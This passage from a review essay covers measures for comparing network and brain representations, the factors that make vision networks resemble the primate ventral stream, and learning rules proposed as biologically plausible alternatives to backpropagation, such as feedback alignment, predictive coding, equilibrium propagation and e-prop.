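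CKA detected no change until 97% of the components had been removed, when the readout's accuracy had already fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Orthogonal Procrustes, an older method, rotates one set of patterns to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. It detected the change once about 85% of the components were gone, when accuracy was 70%. Projection-weighted canonical correlation, which pairs up the most correlated directions in the two systems, detected it at about 55%, when accuracy was still 75%. But it was too sensitive to the random seed. It placed the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds further apart than it placed the seventh layer from any other layer of the same model.

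All three measures did worse on stress tests like those of D'Amour and colleagues. Ding and colleagues took 100 image networks that differed only in their random seeds and correlated the distance between their representations with the difference in their accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images. The average rank correlation was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. So two networks could score as similar on these measures and still fail on different images.

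*ReSi* (2024), by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, is a broader benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. One of its six tests trains some networks on data that contain a shortcut, an artificial mark that reveals the right answer, and others on data where the mark is less reliable or useless. A good measure should rate networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. For ResNet18, an image network, linear prediction, RSA, CKA and Jaccard overlap all scored 0.99 or 1, where 1 is perfect. For BERT models trained to classify film reviews, the same four scored between 0.38 and 0.64. No measure was best everywhere. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for networks that process graphs.

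*Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, a 2024 article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that different similarity measures match up different mechanisms in a network and a brain, and that RSA provides no way to determine which of those mechanisms matter for recognizing objects.

### Agreement, baselines and better stimuli

These failures come mostly from hard cases, and measures agree much more when the differences are large. Ding and colleagues' other benchmarks varied the depth of the layer, the number of deleted components or the seed of a final round of training. In these, all the measures correlated with differences in ability, with rank correlations from 0.36 to 0.91. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared networks trained on three tasks, using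 CKA and a measure based on canonical correlation. Both measures grouped the networks by architecture. When measures that miss different kinds of difference give the same ranking, that ranking is less likely to be an artifact of one formula.

A raw score needs a baseline. The simplest is to shuffle the stimuli in one system, so that its response to the dog is paired with the other's response to the car, and recompute the score. If the shuffled score is 0.91, a real score of 0.93 is almost no evidence that the systems are similar. Untrained networks and repeated runs of a single learning rule are also useful baselines. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds methods that treat both the subjects and the stimuli as samples, so that a conclusion can extend to other subjects and stimuli like them. Its simulations with deep networks suggest that these methods work as intended.

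Baselines don't remove confounds. If all the large objects in a set of images are vehicles, a system that sorts by size really does agree with one that sorts by kind. To remove confounds, Dujmović and colleagues recommend choosing images that separate the rival explanations, as an elephant does by being large but not a vehicle.

### What a score can support

Suppose networks trained by two different rules get a CKA of 0.9 on photographs of animals. If the shuffled score is close to zero and two runs of a single rule reach 0.92, researchers can fairly conclude that the two rules lead to nearly the same large distinctions among these photographs, and expect the same for similar ones. To conclude that both networks have a concept of a dog, they would need images in which dogs vary in size, colour and background, along with wolves and toy dogs that share some of those features. The claim would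 be much stronger if both networks grouped the dogs together and apart from the wolves and toys.

Even then, a faint feature could differ without changing the score, and it might be the one that matters in a rare situation. Researchers can look for it more directly by testing whether a simple readout recovers it from each network, and whether altering that part of the activity changes the behaviour as expected. Lampinen and colleagues use these two conditions together as a working test of whether a pattern represents something. A low score is weak evidence that a concept is missing, since networks that compute the same function without error can still score low.

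## From 2014: what makes trained networks resemble the visual brain

By 2014, networks with many layers could name the objects in ordinary photographs. Early models had covered the first stage of the visual system, and neuroscientists could now compare networks with much more of it. The stages that matter most for recognizing objects form the ventral stream. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects.

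In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues reported that networks that were better at recognizing objects also better predicted the responses of neurons in higher visual cortex. The networks had learned only to classify images. The researchers used brain data only afterwards, to fit the weighted sums of network activity that predicted each neuron's responses. Learning to recognize objects therefore seemed enough to produce brain-like representations. But a network that recognizes objects well may also be larger, or have learned from more or better images, so the correlation couldn't identify the cause.

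### How far better recognition helps

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained over 600 networks from scratch, varying the architecture, size and number of training images. They compared the networks with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT in monkeys, and with the mistakes primates make when identifying objects. More accurate networks made more primate-like mistakes across the whole range of accuracy. The match with neurons rose with accuracy at first, but levelled off.

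On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted these curves, with training compute C in units of 10¹³ operations:

neurons: 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

mistakes: 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

The score for neurons approaches a ceiling of 0.48. The score for mistakes approaches 1, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times more compute. The predicted perfect match in behaviour is therefore a very long extrapolation, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

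Adding training images helped more than adding weights. According to the fit, the best use of ten times the compute is about five times as many training samples and twice as many weights. Architecture mattered most when images were scarce. Convolutional networks matched the neurons fairly well before any training, while vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer, needed many images to catch up. With enough training, the architectures reached similar scores.

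### Images closer to human experience

Many of the networks that neuroscientists use were trained on ImageNet, an image collection built as an engineering challenge. Its usual version has 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog but no category for people. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced an alternative called ecoset, which has 1.5 million images in 565 categories. The categories come from nouns that are common in film and television subtitles and that people rate as concrete.

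They trained two architectures on each collection, ten times each from different random starts. AlexNet is a standard image network, and vNet is a ten-layer network whose units respond to image regions of about the same sizes as in successive human visual areas. They then used RSA to compare the networks with brain scans of higher visual cortex and with people's judgments of how similar objects look. The table gives the gain from ecoset in the final layers, in percentage points of explainable variance, which here means the part of one person's data that the other participants' average can predict.

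| Compared with | AlexNet | vNet |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of 5 people viewing 1,200 scenes | up to 13 | up to 17 |
| Scans of 15 people viewing 92 objects | up to 12 | up to 9 |
| Similarity judgments | 6.8 | 5.7 |

Mehrer and colleagues call the gains modest. In the scan data, vNet kept its advantage when they matched the two collections for number of categories and images, but early visual areas showed no consistent difference.

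The gains were largest for people and animals, although ImageNet has about twice ecoset's share of living things (39% against 19%), so the number of animal pictures can't explain them. Mehrer and colleagues suggest that the choice of categories may matter, as may training networks to tell a dog from a cat instead of one terrier from another. Labels are part of the training data, but they also determine which distinctions the objective rewards, so switching to ecoset changes both the images and the task.

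Other tests of ecoset found small differences. In Gokce and Schrimpf's fits, the ceiling was 0.48 for ecoset and 0.46 for ImageNet. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* tested AlexNet on objects that look like animals, and its tables of similarities were very much alike after training on ecoset and on ImageNet. Larger changes in the data had larger effects. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on photographs of places gave lower scores than predicted from either ecoset or ImageNet, and that training on handwritten digits was barely better than no training.

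### One family of models, trained eight ways

Satellite pictures and microscope images have no everyday object labels, which makes them hard to compare with ImageNet. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, avoided this problem by training eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, from scratch. Five versions learned from 1.7 billion images taken from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. The largest had 7 billion weights, and the other four (Small, Base, Large and Giant) had between 21 million and 1.1 billion. The remaining three versions had 300 million weights each, and each learned from 10 million images of one kind: photographs from the same collection, satellite pictures, or microscope images of cells.

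Raugel and colleagues compared these models with functional MRI recordings from eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four. Functional MRI measures blood flow in small cubes of the brain called voxels, and MEG measures the magnetic fields around the head over time. Their main measure, the encoding score, is the correlation between the recorded activity and a linear prediction from the network, on images that weren't used to fit the prediction. A spatial score measures whether deeper layers match brain areas further from V1, and a temporal score measures whether they match later responses.

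Training raised the mean encoding score over voxels from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. These scores are correlations, so the network explains less than 1% of the variance in a voxel with a score of 0.09 and about 20% in the best voxel. The temporal score reached 0.96 and the spatial score about 0.4. Both were negative before training, because the deepest layers of the untrained network best matched early, low-level responses. The temporal score reached half its final value after 0.7% of training, the encoding score after 2% (about 800 million image presentations), and the spatial score after 4%.

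The network also came to match V1 well before it matched prefrontal areas. A region's distance from V1 correlated at 0.91 with the time its score took to reach half its final value. Regions that took longer tended to expand more in surface area between infancy and adulthood (0.88), to be thicker (0.77), to have slower activity (0.71) and to contain less myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres (−0.85). These properties tend to vary together across the cortex, so we can't tell from the correlations which of them, if any, is related to what the network learns late.

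The final mean encoding score rose slightly with model size, from 0.096 for Small to 0.101 for Base, 0.105 for Large and 0.107 for Giant. Giant has about fifty times as many weights as Small but scored only 0.011 higher. Most of the gain was in higher areas. The 7-billion-weight model's score of 0.09 is lower than Small's, which suggests that the training and size comparisons used different averages, so their gains are hard to compare.

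Training on each kind of image improved all three scores, but ordinary photographs gave significantly higher final scores than satellite or cell images (p < 0.001). The advantage held even in V1. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs resemble what human brains have seen. But the test images were also ordinary photographs, so the networks trained on satellite or cell images had to process unfamiliar kinds of picture. Scanning people while they looked at satellite pictures would help distinguish these explanations.

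### How detailed the objective must be

Every DINOv3 model had the same objective, so these results can't show what the objective contributes. Most models of the visual brain learn either to separate a thousand classes or to distinguish every image from every other. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) tested whether such fine distinctions are necessary.

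They took a pretrained network's representations of ImageNet images, found the direction in which these varied most, and split the images at the median along it to make two classes. A split along the next direction made four, and they continued up to 64. They then trained new networks from scratch to predict only these labels, using the same images, architecture and training recipe as for a network trained on the usual 1,000 classes. With eight classes, a label carries at most three bits, compared with about ten for a thousand classes.

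Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network's RSA scores for the human ventral stream and monkey IT. They did even better at predicting which objects people judge to be similar. On that test, the network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, outscored every pretrained model that Mehta and Bonner tried, including CLIP itself and DINOv3. Coarse training on 10,000 images, about 1% of the set, beat 1,000-class training on the full set. With linear prediction instead of RSA for the ventral stream, eight classes only came close to the 1,000-class score, and 32 classes matched it.

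The content of the labels mattered. When Mehta and Bonner split the same images into the same number of classes by their raw pixels, a split that mostly reflects brightness and colour, the trained networks had lower scores for higher visual cortex than an untrained one.

Labels derived from CLIP may pass on some of what CLIP learned from its captions. Each label contains at most three bits, but choosing the classes can draw on much more knowledge. Mehta and Bonner therefore made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class network in the ventral stream and beat it on similarity judgments, but did slightly worse than networks trained on the CLIP-derived classes. The hand-made classes do not depend on CLIP, but they do use knowledge of the brain, because Mehta and Bonner chose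 distinctions that are among the best-documented principles of how the ventral stream is organized. Networks trained on labels from WordNet, a general hierarchy of nouns, needed 57 classes to beat the 1,000-class network in the ventral stream.

The objective also affects which layer corresponds to which brain area. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on different visual tasks with neurons in V1 and V4. In most of the networks, V4 matched a later layer than V1 did, just as V4 comes after V1 in the brain. Both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points, so architecture alone doesn't produce the order.

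### What differing networks have in common

Conwell, Prince and colleagues compared a large number of existing models that differed in architecture, task and training images in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (2024). *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026), which reused nearly all of these models, lists the 2024 study among several in which training data and objective often mattered more than architecture or size once other factors were held constant. Gokce and Schrimpf point out that this approach is weakened by the many different recipes used to train downloaded models.

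Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for what such networks share. They broke each network's activity into principal components and gave each component d a score:

universality(d) = median over the other networks of r(d, network)

Here r is the correlation between the component and its best linear prediction from another network. A score near 1 means the other networks typically contain the component too, and a score near 0 means they don't. Chen and Bonner also measured how well brain scans of eight people predicted each component.

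They did this for 20 copies of one network from different random starts, 19 architectures trained on one task, and nine networks with the same architecture trained on different tasks. In all three groups, most components were specific to one network and bore little similarity to the brain. A small number were shared by nearly all the networks, and these matched the brain best. The rank correlation between universality and similarity to the brain was 0.61 for the random starts, 0.65 for the architectures and 0.68 for the tasks. Much of this correlation arises because shared components also tend to carry the most variance. With variance held constant, the correlations fell to 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32.

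Untrained networks also shared components, but these mostly encoded features such as broad brightness gradients and matched the brain much less well. In the last layers of the trained networks, the shared components grouped images by meaning, with clusters for food, sports, animals and people.

When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal components, its RSA score against the visual cortex stayed the same or rose slightly. This is good evidence that the shared components account for the match to the brain. A network can therefore have a high RSA score even when most of its components differ from those of other networks.

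Mahner and colleagues asked which factors produce the shared part. They described how each of 162 models represents 22,248 pictures of objects, using 50 dimensions with no negative weights, so that one might have high weights for food and another for red things. They scored agreement from 0 (chance) to 1. The most universal dimension scored 0.54 across models, while repeated runs on a single model typically scored 0.84. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted IT neurons (a correlation of 0.74 across models) and people's judgments (0.76). Human raters found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal.

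They concluded that no single factor explains universality. Architecture had a small, non-significant effect, as did training on ImageNet's 1,000 categories instead of about 21,000. The objective mattered more. Among networks with the same architecture and training images but different visual tasks, the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation. Some of the null results come from very small groups. The comparison of training data had six networks on each side. Two families of label-free objectives differed by a large margin, 1.76 standard deviations, but with only ten networks the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

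The two studies also disagree about how much the shared part matters within a network. Chen and Bonner's universal components tended to be the strongest, while Mahner and colleagues found almost no relation (0.08) between how universal a dimension is and how much it contributes to a model's similarity structure. The studies divide up network activity differently, so the amount of sharing they find depends partly on the method.

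The factors rank differently in a test of specific perceptual effects. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, checked 32 networks for 15 known properties of human or monkey vision. Architecture had the strongest effect, ahead of training data and training method. Among networks trained on ImageNet, for example, no vision transformer followed Weber's law, which says that the smallest change people notice is proportional to the original size, while convolutional networks commonly did. The data still mattered for some properties. Transformers trained on scenes or faces did follow the law, and only networks trained on faces showed the Thatcher effect, in which altered features stand out more in an upright face than in an upside-down one. The ranking may favour architecture because the study compared 14 architectures but only three kinds of images.

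### The learning rule stayed the same

Nearly all the trained networks in these studies learned by backpropagation. The optimizers varied, but mostly along with the architecture. Mehta and Bonner trained ResNet-50 with SGD and their other networks with AdamW. The benefit of coarse labels appeared with both, so it probably doesn't depend on the optimizer. Gokce and Schrimpf used SGD for most of their networks and the developers' own recipes for the rest. None of these experiments was designed to train one architecture with different optimizers, or with different ways of assigning credit, and compare the results with the brain.

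Because these studies use the same learning rule throughout, they can rank data, objective and architecture, but they can't show whether the learning rule matters.

The shared components have the same problem. They may reflect the structure of the visual world, which any good learner would discover, or a bias of gradient descent, which all the networks had in common. Lampinen and colleagues found that trained networks encode easy features much more strongly than hard ones, and that the optimizer can change the size of that difference. Changing the random starts, architectures or tasks doesn't remove a bias that comes from the learning rule. Chen and Bonner make a related point that if networks all learned to count red pixels, they would share a component that is useless for explaining vision.

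The best argument against this worry is the brain, which almost certainly doesn't compute exact gradients by backpropagation. If its representations share components with those of the networks, these components probably don't depend on backpropagation. But the overlap is partial, and the brain differs from the networks in its learning rule, wiring and experience. Any of these differences might explain some of the gap between the 0.48 ceiling and a perfect score.

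Part of the overlap doesn't depend on learning. In Mehta and Bonner's comparison, an untrained network matched monkey V1 better than any trained one, so a high V1 score is almost no evidence about a learning rule. An effect of the learning rule is easier to look for in the higher visual areas, where training makes a large difference. Mehrer and colleagues had already suggested more realistic learning rules as a topic for future work. Testing them requires a rule other than backpropagation that can train a network well enough to recognize objects, and researchers began comparing such networks with the brain in 2020.

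## From 2016: rules that learn without exact backpropagation

Most alternatives to backpropagation come from attempts to explain how a brain could work out how much each connection contributed to an error. Neuroscientists had long doubted that real neurons have the information backpropagation needs, and from 2016 they showed that several simpler rules can also train networks with hidden layers. Some of these rules estimate the same gradient as backpropagation, while others lower a different quantity. This difference is the best guide to whether the networks they train should end up with the same representations.

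### Backpropagation with one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer turns an input x into hidden activity h = f(W₀x), and then into an output y = Wh. W₀ and W are tables of weights, and f is a function such as the S-shaped curve in the area 7a models. If the target is y*, the error is e = y* − y, and the objective is half the sum of the squared errors. With step size η, backpropagation changes the weights by

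ΔW = η e hᵀ

ΔW₀ = η [(Wᵀe) ∘ f′] xᵀ

Here f′ is the slope of f at each hidden unit's current input, and ∘ multiplies unit by unit. In the first equation, a weight changes in proportion to the activity at one end times the error at the other. Hidden units have no targets, so the second equation computes an error for each one by adding up the output errors, each multiplied by the weight from that hidden unit to that output.

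The smallest example is a linear network with one unit in each layer, so the output is w × w₀ × x. Suppose both weights start at 1, the input is 1 and the target is 2. The output and the error are both 1, and the first update raises each weight by η. With very small steps, the weights rise together until each is about 1.41. Any two weights whose product is 2 fit the data equally well, so the same example can show which weights other rules reach.

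### Why neuroscientists doubted it

The best-known difficulty is the term Wᵀe, because to compute it the brain would need feedback connections whose strengths exactly mirror those of the forward connections. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, recount that Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. The cortex has many two-way connections, but neuroscientists don't believe that the two directions match as precisely as backpropagation requires. Lillicrap and colleagues also report Francis Crick's 1989 objection that backpropagation seemed to need rapid signals back along axons from every synapse. Signals do travel back along axons, but orders of magnitude too slowly.

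Timing is another problem, because backpropagation first computes an output, then holds all the activity in memory while errors travel back. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists these separate phases among the method's implausible features, and adds that learning signals strongly affect activity in living brains, whereas backpropagation leaves activity unchanged. Errors can also be negative, but firing rates cannot, so a brain would have to encode negative errors some other way, such as by firing below a baseline.

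Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, list what a biologically plausible learning rule would need. A synapse should change according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, and possibly a chemical signal that reaches many synapses. Neurons should compute only from their weighted inputs, with little outside control, and the wiring should fit the known anatomy of the cortex.

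### A test for sorting the rules

Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, give a simple test of whether a rule improves an objective L. If the steps are small, L falls when

Σ (∂L/∂w) Δw < 0,

where the sum runs over all the weights. Geometrically, the update must point within 90 degrees of the steepest way down. This is a weak requirement. Two rules can both pass it and still reach different solutions if the data and objective leave several open. The converse also holds, since Bredenberg and Savin show that infinitely many objectives can share a single minimum. Finding a network at the minimum of some objective therefore doesn't show that its rule was lowering that objective.

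### Sending errors back through random weights

Lillicrap and colleagues replaced Wᵀ with a table B of random numbers that never change. Their rule, feedback alignment, leaves the update of W as it was and changes the hidden weights by

ΔW₀ = η [(Be) ∘ f′] xᵀ.

This helps if Be points within 90 degrees of Wᵀe, meaning eᵀWBe must be positive on average. With random weights, the angle starts at about 90 degrees, so at first the hidden units receive almost no useful guidance. The angle then shrinks because the forward weights come to resemble the feedback weights.

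A linear network shows why. Suppose W₀ starts at zero and the network sees one example with error e. The rule makes W₀ equal to ηBexᵀ, so W₀ now contains a copy of B. If the same example comes again and the error has hardly changed, the hidden activity is ηBe|x|², where |x|² is the sum of the squared inputs. The update to the output weights is then

ΔW = η² |x|² e eᵀ Bᵀ,

so part of Bᵀ has passed into W. This change raises eᵀWBe by η²|x|²|e|²|Be|², which cannot be negative. B never changes, but it alters W₀, and W₀ then alters W.

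In the example with two weights, the worst case is a feedback weight of −1. At first the hidden weight moves the wrong way, and the error grows from 1 to 3. But as the hidden weight becomes negative, the output weight also falls until it is negative, like the feedback weight. The weights end at −2.20 and −0.91, whose product is 2. The network computes the same function as the one trained with backpropagation, but its hidden unit responds in the opposite direction.

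On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, feedback alignment averaged 2.1% errors on new images over 20 runs, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. When Lillicrap and colleagues deleted a random half of both the forward and feedback connections, its error rate was still only 2.4%. A four-layer network trained with feedback alignment also fitted a test function better than a three-layer one. However, *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* (Amit, 2019) notes that the method's performance gets worse as layers are added, although normalizing each layer's outputs brought it close to backpropagation in some architectures.

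Feedback alignment still sends errors back one layer at a time. Direct feedback alignment, which Nøkland proposed in 2016, gives each layer l its own random table and sends it the output error directly:

ΔWₗ = η [(Bₗe) ∘ f′ₗ] hₗ₋₁ᵀ.

With a single hidden layer, the two methods are identical. Both use the error from the same objective as backpropagation and usually lower that objective once the weights have aligned. But their updates are a biased version of the gradient and in general aren't the exact gradient of any objective. When several solutions fit the data, the methods can therefore favour a different one from backpropagation.

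### Letting activity settle before changing weights

Predictive coding avoids a separate backward pass by letting hidden activity adjust to the target. Each layer predicts the next, and extra neurons represent the difference between prediction and activity. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (2019) contrasts such models with ones that have a simpler architecture but need outside control signals.

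In Whittington and Bogacz's version, let a be the summed input to the hidden units, which may now differ from W₀x. The two prediction errors are

ε₁ = a − W₀x and ε₀ = (y* − W f(a)) / s,

where s is the variance that the model assumes at the output. With the input and target held fixed, a changes at the rate −ε₁ + f′ ∘ (Wᵀε₀) until it settles. The weights then change by

ΔW₀ = η ε₁ xᵀ and ΔW = η ε₀ f(a)ᵀ.

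Each update is the product of activity at the two ends of the connection. When a stops changing, ε₁ equals f′ ∘ (Wᵀε₀), which is backpropagation's formula for the hidden error. The two rules differ because a has moved from the value it had when the network made its prediction. Whittington and Bogacz show that the difference disappears when the network predicts the target perfectly, and becomes small when its prediction is close or when s is large.

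In the two-weight example, the total energy that predictive coding lowers is e²/(2(s + w²)) after settling, while backpropagation lowers e²/2. Both are zero only when the error e is zero, but a larger output weight w also lowers predictive coding's energy. With s = 1, the weights end at 1.38 and 1.45 instead of 1.41 each. With s = 100, the w² term hardly matters, and the first step is almost the same as backpropagation's apart from its size. So predictive coding approximates the gradient of the same objective when s is large, and otherwise descends a slightly different objective with the same zero-error solutions.

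Whittington and Bogacz trained networks with two hidden layers of 600 units on the digits. Backpropagation and predictive coding (with s at either 1 or 100) all had error rates of 1.7% to 1.8% on held-out images. Predictive coding still uses Wᵀ. If its forward and backward weights start equal, they stay equal because both receive the same update.

### Comparing two states of the same network

Contrastive Hebbian learning doesn't need separate error neurons. It works in networks with two-way connections whose activity settles by lowering an energy. The network first settles with only the input fixed (the "minus" state), and then with the correct output fixed as well (the "plus" state). Each weight changes by

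Δwᵢⱼ = η (xᵢ⁺xⱼ⁺ − xᵢ⁻xⱼ⁻),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the activities of the two units it connects. This is gradient descent on the difference in energy between the two states, which isn't the output error, though both are zero when the network already gives the correct output.

Equilibrium propagation, from Scellier and Bengio (2017), turns this into an estimate of the usual gradient. Instead of fixing the outputs in the second state, it pulls them weakly towards the target with strength β, and changes each weight by

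Δwᵢⱼ = (η/β)(xᵢᵝxⱼᵝ − xᵢ⁰xⱼ⁰).

As β shrinks towards zero, the learning rule becomes exact gradient descent on the output error. Like a large output variance in predictive coding, a weak pull brings learning closer to exact gradient descent, but the network must then learn from tiny differences that noise can easily hide.

O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that the cortex uses this kind of comparison, with a prediction followed by an outcome within about a fifth of a second. The error is the difference between two positive levels of activity, so the brain needs no negative firing rates. He cites an experiment in which Jang and colleagues drove pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation for 200 milliseconds at a time. Connections strengthened when the rate rose halfway through from 25 to 50 spikes a second, and weakened when it fell from 50 to 25. They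 didn't change when the rate stayed constant, even at 50, where a rule based only on total joint activity would have predicted the most strengthening. The experiment is good evidence about how one kind of synapse responds to change over time, but it did not test whether such changes carry errors across many layers, as O'Reilly's theory requires.

### Prospective configuration

Neural activity moves during settling, which makes predictive coding differ from backpropagation. Although researchers often treated this movement as a flaw to suppress, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that it is an advantage and that the brain learns this way. Under their principle, called prospective configuration, neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and synapses then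 change to make that activity permanent.

Their example is a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day it smells salmon but hears no water because its ear is injured. Backpropagation weakens the path from sight to sound, including the part that also leads to smell, so the bear will expect less salmon next time.

Suppose one hidden unit feeds both expectations and every weight starts at 1. When backpropagation has lowered the expected sound from 1 to 0.78, it has also lowered the expected smell to 0.88. Under predictive coding, the hidden unit's activity settles at a lower level, which creates an error in the smell prediction too. The rule therefore strengthens the connection to smell, so the expected smell is still 0.96 when the expected sound has dropped to 0.78.

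Song and colleagues measured such side effects by comparing the direction in which a weight update moved the output with the direction of the target. The two directions match exactly in a network without hidden layers. In deeper networks, the agreement declined under backpropagation but stayed much higher under prospective configuration. With learning rates tuned separately for each rule, prospective configuration also learned better when weights changed after every example, when training data were few, when tasks alternated, and in image-recognition and reward-learning tests.

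The argument that the brain works this way relies on comparisons with experiments on people and rats. In one, people learned to resist a push on a stick, and a blue or red background signalled the direction of the push. When they later felt the push that had been paired with blue on a red background, that single trial changed how they resisted on blue trials. Song and colleagues' small model reproduced this because the familiar push activated the hidden unit for the blue context. A network with the same layout trained by backpropagation left that unit's outgoing weights unchanged, because the background wasn't blue.

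In another experiment, people chose between two options, one of which was always more likely to pay. When they failed to win and then switched, their brain signal for expected reward rose, as if one option's failure had raised the value of the other. Prospective configuration reproduced this too, but backpropagation didn't. Song and colleagues report the same outcome for an animal conditioning experiment where feedback changed what the animals learned about a stimulus that wasn't present.

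These results are stronger evidence against backpropagation in simple feedforward networks than against backpropagation in general, because a recurrent network can learn by backpropagation to infer a hidden context from feedback. More abstract statistical models had also explained the data. In the University of Oxford's *Study shows that the way the brain learns is different*, Bogacz acknowledges "a big gap" between the abstract models and detailed knowledge of the anatomy of brain networks.

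Song and colleagues point out that the output error is the same function of the weights in both of their networks, so comparing them isolates the effect of the learning rule. Prospective configuration reduces the network's energy after its activity settles, rather than this error. The same weights fit the data perfectly under both rules, but the rules change the weights along different paths and may therefore reach different perfect fits.

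### Local traces and broadcast signals

Recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, have to assign credit over time as well as across layers. Backpropagation through time, the standard method, stores the network's whole history and replays it in reverse. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2019), in *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time*, showed that the gradient for the weight from unit i to unit j can also take the form

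Σₜ Lⱼ(t) × traceⱼᵢ(t).

The trace records how the synapse's recent input has affected the receiving neuron. The synapse can update it moment by moment, without using any error information. The learning signal Lⱼ(t) measures how much neuron j's activity at time t affects present and future errors.

The formula is exact, but it depends on future errors, which are not yet available to the network. The e-prop rule instead uses a signal that is available at the time. In the simplest version, this is the current output error sent through random weights, as in direct feedback alignment. Suppose neuron A makes neuron B fire, and B then causes a mistake a moment later. E-prop adjusts B's synapses for part of the mistake but does not adjust A's synapses for their effect through B. It therefore approximates the gradient of the same objective but systematically leaves out certain indirect effects.

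*Generalizing E-prop to Deep Networks* (Millidge, 2025) explains how the omission reduces memory and computation. An exact method that also runs forward in time must track how every weight influences every unit. For a layer of 1,000 units, this requires storing about a billion numbers and performing about a trillion operations at each step, while e-prop stores about a million numbers. Millidge derived a version of e-prop for networks with many layers but ran no experiments with it.

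The reward rule from the area 7a experiments follows the gradient on average but broadcasts only one number. Lillicrap and colleagues note that such rules learn significantly more slowly in larger networks, because one reward contains less information about any single neuron.

### An objective for every layer

Credit doesn't have to cross layers at all if each layer has its own objective. Illing, Ventura and colleagues (2021), in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions*, built such a rule, called CLAPP, around eye movements. While the eyes rest on a moving object, a layer should be able to predict its own next activity. After the eyes jump to something else, the prediction should fail. The rule scores the match between the predicted activity Pz(t) and the actual activity z(t + 1) as u = z(t + 1)ᵀPz(t), and each layer lowers

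max(0, 1 − ku),

where k is 1 while the eyes rest and −1 after a jump. Each weight changes by a step proportional to

k × (the receiving neuron's predicted activity) × (the slope of its response) × (the input activity),

and stops changing once u has the right sign and is large enough. A related update covers the neurons that make the prediction. Only k and a signal for whether the layer judged correctly need to reach all its neurons.

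Illing and colleagues used a local learning rule to train a six-layer network on unlabeled photographs. A simple readout, trained afterward, classified photographs correctly 73.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% for an untrained network. Training the layers separately accounted for much of the remaining gap with backpropagation. With the loss from a less strictly local version of the rule, accuracy was 80.3% when backpropagation ran through the whole network and 75.0% when each layer learned separately. On videos of human actions, though, separate training did better, with 41.6% compared with 36.1%.

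CLAPP follows the exact gradient of a different set of objectives. An early layer learns whatever helps its own predictions and receives no signal about what would help later layers. Illing and colleagues say that it is not a general method of credit assignment.

A few rules don't lower any stated objective. Hebbian rules are the usual examples, but Marblestone and colleagues note that certain versions do minimize reconstruction error, as the early vision models did. The rule in a Hopfield network is a better example. It stores a pattern by linking the units that are active in it, so the network can later complete the pattern from a fragment. Bredenberg and Savin point out that the rule is useful because of the stable states it creates, not because it directly minimizes an objective.

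### How far the rules scale

Most of these results come from small problems, and researchers soon tested the rules on harder ones. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tested feedback alignment and versions of target propagation, which gives each layer a desired activity instead of an error. Many of these methods did well on handwritten digits, but they did significantly worse than backpropagation on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet.

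Researchers have since used these rules to train much deeper networks. *μPC* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers by rescaling the weights according to the network's width and depth. *Error Highways* (Mohammadi and Ororbia, 2026) traced the earlier failures to a learning signal that fades quickly as it moves inwards from the fixed input and output. It added connections that carry the output error directly to selected hidden layers, and also trained networks of up to 128 layers.

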